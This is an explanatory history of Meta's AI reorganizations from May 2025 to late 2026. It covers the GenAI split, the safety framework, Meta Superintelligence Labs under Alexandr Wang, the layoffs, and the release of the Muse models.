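Meta did have a written procedure for its most advanced models. Meta (2025) had published version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* in February, which covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to test whether a model would help someone carry out specific scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network. It would then assign the model to one of three levels:

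- **Critical:** The model would make a scenario possible that could not otherwise happen, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough. Meta stops development.
- **High:** The model would help significantly but would not make any scenario possible by itself. Meta does not release it.
- **Moderate:** The model would not help significantly. Meta can release it.

Before a release, the "relevant research and/or product teams" and, if needed, reviewers from other fields assess the risk that remains after safety measures. "A leadership team" then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safety measures. Meta did not say who was on this team. After the split, both units could have counted as relevant teams for a Llama model intended for the assistant, and no published account specifies which would have done the review.

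Meta had a separate review process for privacy, harm to minors and other risks from ordinary features, and it was changing that process at the time. Four days after the memo, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. They had obtained internal documents about the new process, in which a product team would fill out a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Human review would no longer be the default, and product teams would decide whether to ask for it.

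Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy.

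The new reviews and Cox's memo both gave product teams more control over their own work. But the reviews applied across the company, and Meta had begun introducing them before the memo. Allyn and Bond don't mention the split or the new units, so their report isn't evidence that Cox gave AI Products any new authority over safety.

Meta later made it clearer who is responsible for its most advanced models. On 8 April 2026 it announced a revised framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Under the framework, the chief AI officer oversees all testing and safety measures, and a director of alignment and risk carries out the assessments. One passage allows either of them to approve a model, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. Meta had no chief AI officer when Cox split GenAI. It created the position on 30 June 2025,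 when it put both of his new units under Alexandr Wang.

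## How Meta Superintelligence Labs absorbed both units

On 30 June 2025, 34 days after Cox's memo, Zuckerberg placed AI Products, AGI Foundations and FAIR in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). He put Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge. On 19 August Wang dissolved AGI Foundations. Zuckerberg had first asked Wang for advice in April, so he was already thinking about rebuilding Meta's AI work when Cox divided the GenAI group.

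### The recruiting drive and the Scale AI deal

In early June, news reports said Zuckerberg was personally recruiting a team of about 50 people to work on superintelligence, partly at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. Goldman (2025) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that the term has no agreed definition. It usually means an AI system that far surpasses people at almost everything.

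Wang was the most expensive recruit. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, and Wang stepped down as Scale's chief executive to join Meta. Scale employed contractors around the world to label training data for AI companies, so Wang knew the industry's main laboratories as customers. He was not a computer scientist, and Goldman thought Meta's many AI researchers might not welcome him as their leader.

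The deal was not an outright acquisition. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made similar deals with the startups Inflection, Adept and Character AI, getting the people and technology they wanted without buying the businesses. Fortune (2025) noted that antitrust regulators find such deals harder to block.

On a podcast in October 2026, Zuckerberg and Wang described how Meta Superintelligence Labs began. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Zuckerberg started asking for advice in April 2025, shortly after Llama 4's poor reception. Wang was in a staff meeting when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask if he had time for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. He recommended a small team of exceptional people and a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg recalled that he disliked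 the direction Meta was taking with Llama 4 and was ready to replace much of the team.

The Scale deal took five or six weeks from the first call, according to an interview with Wang translated in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). If the first call was the one in April, the two sides reached a deal between mid-May and 11 June. Cox sent his memo on 27 May, so Zuckerberg was either still negotiating with Wang or had just finished.

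Both men gave these accounts while promoting a successful new model, and had reason to make the rebuilding sound more deliberate than it was. But Fortune had reported in June 2025 that they began spending more time together that April, which supports the date they gave. Zuckerberg's comment about Llama 4 is more negative than his public remarks at the time, and somewhat supports LeCun's claim that Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people behind the model.

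A colleague of Wang's at Meta gave Big Technology a similar explanation in mid-2026. In this account, Llama 4 was a "public disappointment" that led Zuckerberg to treat AI as the foundation of the whole company, no longer as one bet among many. Zuckerberg then focused on getting Meta more computing power and researchers.

None of these accounts reveals whether Cox knew about the talks with Wang when he wrote his memo. If he did, he may have split the group partly to make room for new leaders, which would fit Axios' report that Meta wanted more flexibility as it added technical leaders. Otherwise, he was reorganizing the group while Zuckerberg was considering a much larger change.

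Zuckerberg kept hiring through June. Fortune (2025) reported that four OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, agreed to join Meta on Friday, 27 June. Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs the following Monday.

### Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June

Fortune obtained the memo and published it in full. Zuckerberg wrote that MSL would include Meta's existing foundations, product and FAIR teams, along with "a new lab focused on developing the next generation of our models." Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and the head of MSL. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, would partner with Wang to lead MSL and run the work on AI products and applied research.

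Hayes was the only leader from the May reorganization whom Zuckerberg mentioned, leaving out Cox, Al-Dahle and Frenkel. "Nat will work with Connor to define his role going forward," Zuckerberg wrote. "His" could refer to either man, but Friedman now had the responsibility for AI products that Cox had given Hayes five weeks earlier. In July Meta moved Hayes to run Threads.

Zuckerberg said he was excited about Llama 4.1 and 4.2 and that Meta was committed to building out these models, which powered an assistant with more than a billion monthly users. At the same time, the new lab would begin research on the next generation, aiming to reach the frontier "in the next year or so." AGI Foundations would therefore keep improving Meta's existing models while another team built their successors.

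This took away much of what AGI Foundations had gained in May, when Cox made it responsible for reasoning, voice and multimedia as well as Llama. Zuckerberg had hired people to do the same kinds of work. His memo listed 11 new researchers, eight of whom, by his descriptions, had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI or Google. Bi had helped create GPT-4o's voice mode, and Johan Schalkwyk had been technical lead for Maya, a voice assistant from the startup Sesame.

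Zuckerberg wrote that he would ask "several people across the AI org" to join the lab, and one of the 11 hires, Joel Pobar, was returning after an earlier 11 years at Meta. But most of the founding group came from outside the company, including seven from OpenAI. Meta had offered some OpenAI researchers signing bonuses, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put at up to $100 million.

Zuckerberg also wrote that he had spent "the past few months" meeting people at Meta, other labs and startups to put the group together. Because he wrote this long before anyone was celebrating the results, it is better evidence than the later podcast that his search overlapped with the May split. It does not show that he had already decided to close AGI Foundations. If he had wanted to close it, he would have had little reason to promise two more Llama models, unless he was trying to keep the staff from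 leaving.

### The end of Behemoth and AGI Foundations

In July, the New York Times reported that the teams working on Behemoth had stopped running new tests on the model after Zuckerberg created MSL, and that the lab's leaders had discussed building a closed model. According to Capital Brief, the newspaper reported in August that Meta would abandon Behemoth after disappointing tests. *Meta restructures AI lab into four units, eyes potential job cuts* reports that Wang's team was building a new model from scratch and preferred to keep it closed. Meta was also considering using other companies' models in the meantime.

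These reports relied on unnamed sources, but later events support them. Meta never released Behemoth. By January 2026 it had not released Llama 4.1 or 4.2 either, despite Zuckerberg's promise.

The next reorganization leaked before it happened. Reuters' *Meta plans fourth AI restructuring in six months, report says* (2025) relayed an article in The Information that correctly described four groups inside MSL. Capital Brief repeats the count of four reorganizations without listing them, but the May split, the creation of MSL and the August changes make only three.

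Wang sent his memo on Tuesday, 19 August, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025). The first of the four groups was TBD Lab, short for "to be determined," which Wang led. The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* quotes his description of it as "a small team focused on training and scaling large models." The lab took charge of all Meta's large language models, including Llama.

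Robert Fergus continued to lead the second group, FAIR. Wang wanted it to become "an innovation engine for MSL" that would supply ideas for TBD Lab's training runs. This was a large change for a laboratory that had mostly chosen its own research. Friedman ran the third group, Products and Applied Research. Aparna Ramani, a vice president who had run AI, data and developer infrastructure, led the fourth, MSL Infra, which built the computing systems the others needed.

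The memo also dissolved AGI Foundations, 84 days after Cox had created it. *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* (Glover, 2025) reports that Wang sent its staff to the product, infrastructure and FAIR groups. Glover noticed that Wang did not list TBD Lab as a destination. Some of the unit's staff may have joined TBD Lab earlier, at Zuckerberg's invitation, but the Llama developers did not move as a group to the lab, which now controlled the model. The Information expected TBD Lab's leaders to include Jack Rae, Ruoming Pang, Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren and Pei Sun. Meta had recruited all five from outside that summer.

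Accounts of the memo differ on Frenkel's role. Capital Brief, citing Bloomberg, reported that he and Al-Dahle would work on "strategic MSL initiatives" and report to Alexandr Wang. Chang and Wang, who also used Bloomberg, wrote the same. Glover instead names Frenkel and Ramani as leaders of MSL Infra. Both versions may be partly right, since an infrastructure project could count as a strategic initiative and both have Frenkel reporting to Alexandr Wang. But in Bloomberg's version, Ramani leads MSL Infra alone. Frenkel probably worked on infrastructure in some senior role, but it is uncertain whether he shared the leadership.

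For Al-Dahle the accounts agree. Two and a half years after Zuckerberg chose him to lead GenAI, he no longer headed a team.

Meta can't have closed AGI Foundations because of its results after the split. The unit existed for less than three months, and Wang said in the Huxiu interview that training a frontier model takes many months. Executives had criticized the team over Llama 4, according to Glover, but the GenAI group had built and released that model before the split. Meta's leaders had evidently lost faith in the people or their methods, and Cox had not changed either very much in May.

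### What carried over from May to August

| | 27 May | 30 June | 19 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the models | AGI Foundations, under Al-Dahle and Frenkel | The same team for Llama 4.1 and 4.2, and a new lab for the next generation | TBD Lab, under Wang |
| Who built the products | AI Products, under Hayes | The same team, with Friedman now heading AI products | Products and Applied Research, under Friedman |
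| Where FAIR stood | Separate from both units | Inside MSL | Inside MSL, supplying ideas to TBD Lab |
| Who reported to whom | Cox oversaw both units and FAIR | Wang led MSL, with Friedman as his partner | The group leaders reported to Wang, and Wang to Zuckerberg |

Wang kept the main idea of the May split, that one team should build the models and another the products, but he also gave the product team, Friedman's group, some researchers. The group did applied research and took in some AGI Foundations staff, so it could probably adapt a model for the assistant with less help than AI Products had needed.

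The largest change was in senior leadership. Cox had overseen generative AI since Meta created the GenAI group, but Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg, which cut Cox out, according to *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Meta replied that Cox "remains heavily involved" in its broader AI efforts, including the systems that recommend posts, but did not dispute that he had lost generative AI. Cox remained chief product officer and still ran the apps, so the teams building the models and those running Facebook and Instagram no longer shared a boss below Zuckerberg.

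This made some disputes easier to settle and others harder. The model builders and the assistant's developers could now take their disagreements to Wang, whose only job was AI, instead of to Cox. But Wang also led TBD Lab, so he would often have to choose between his own team's plans and Friedman's. A disagreement between the assistant's developers and, say, the managers of WhatsApp might now have to go to Zuckerberg.

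In June, Zuckerberg had presented Friedman as Wang's partner in leading the division, but in August Friedman was one of several group leaders who reported to Wang, according to *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025). An organization chart that The Information updated in January 2026 still lists the two men as co-leaders, but shows only Wang reporting to Zuckerberg.

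### From August 2025 to late 2026

Meta froze hiring at MSL around the time of Wang's memo, and Wang had to approve any exceptions. Glover, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that Meta had by then recruited more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from its rivals, including over 20 from OpenAI. Longtime employees resented the newcomers' pay, and some threatened to quit.

On 22 October Meta cut about 600 jobs at MSL, which had several thousand employees. Wang wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Cox had tried to solve the same problem in May by reducing the dependencies between teams, without layoffs. The cuts spared TBD Lab and fell on the rest of the division, where Wang had sent the staff of AGI Foundations two months before. Bloomberg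 does not say how many of the 600 had worked there.

Five days later, Vishal Shah, who had led Meta's metaverse work for four years, moved to MSL to run AI products under Friedman, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025). This role was the closest to Hayes's old job; Hayes had been running Threads since July. Al-Dahle left Meta, and Airbnb made him its chief technology officer in January 2026. It is unclear what Frenkel did after the August reorganization.

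The first model from the rebuilt organization came out on 8 April 2026, a year and three days after Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as a reasoning model that can work with images, use software tools and coordinate several AI agents. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, and it replaced Llama in the Meta AI assistant. Version 1.1 followed on 9 July, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* reports improvements in coding and operating a computer. Meta did not give up open models completely, and in August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small open model that people can run on their own computers.

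In September Meta also launched Muse, a personal agent app that carries out tasks for its user. Wang told his interviewer that fewer than 200 people developed it. They had a prototype within two weeks in February and spent the next seven months making it reliable. They listed more than 100 things the agent should be able to do, then tested and trained the model on each one. Work like this requires model builders and product developers to cooperate closely, even if they belong to separate groups. People downloaded the app more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, according to figures Witman cites.

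Muse Wonder, the lab's first model that Meta considers to be at the frontier, followed on 12 October 2026. Zuckerberg had hoped to reach the frontier in "the next year or so," and it took a little over 15 months. The notes to *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), his podcast interview about the model, describe the creation of MSL as "a complete talent reboot."
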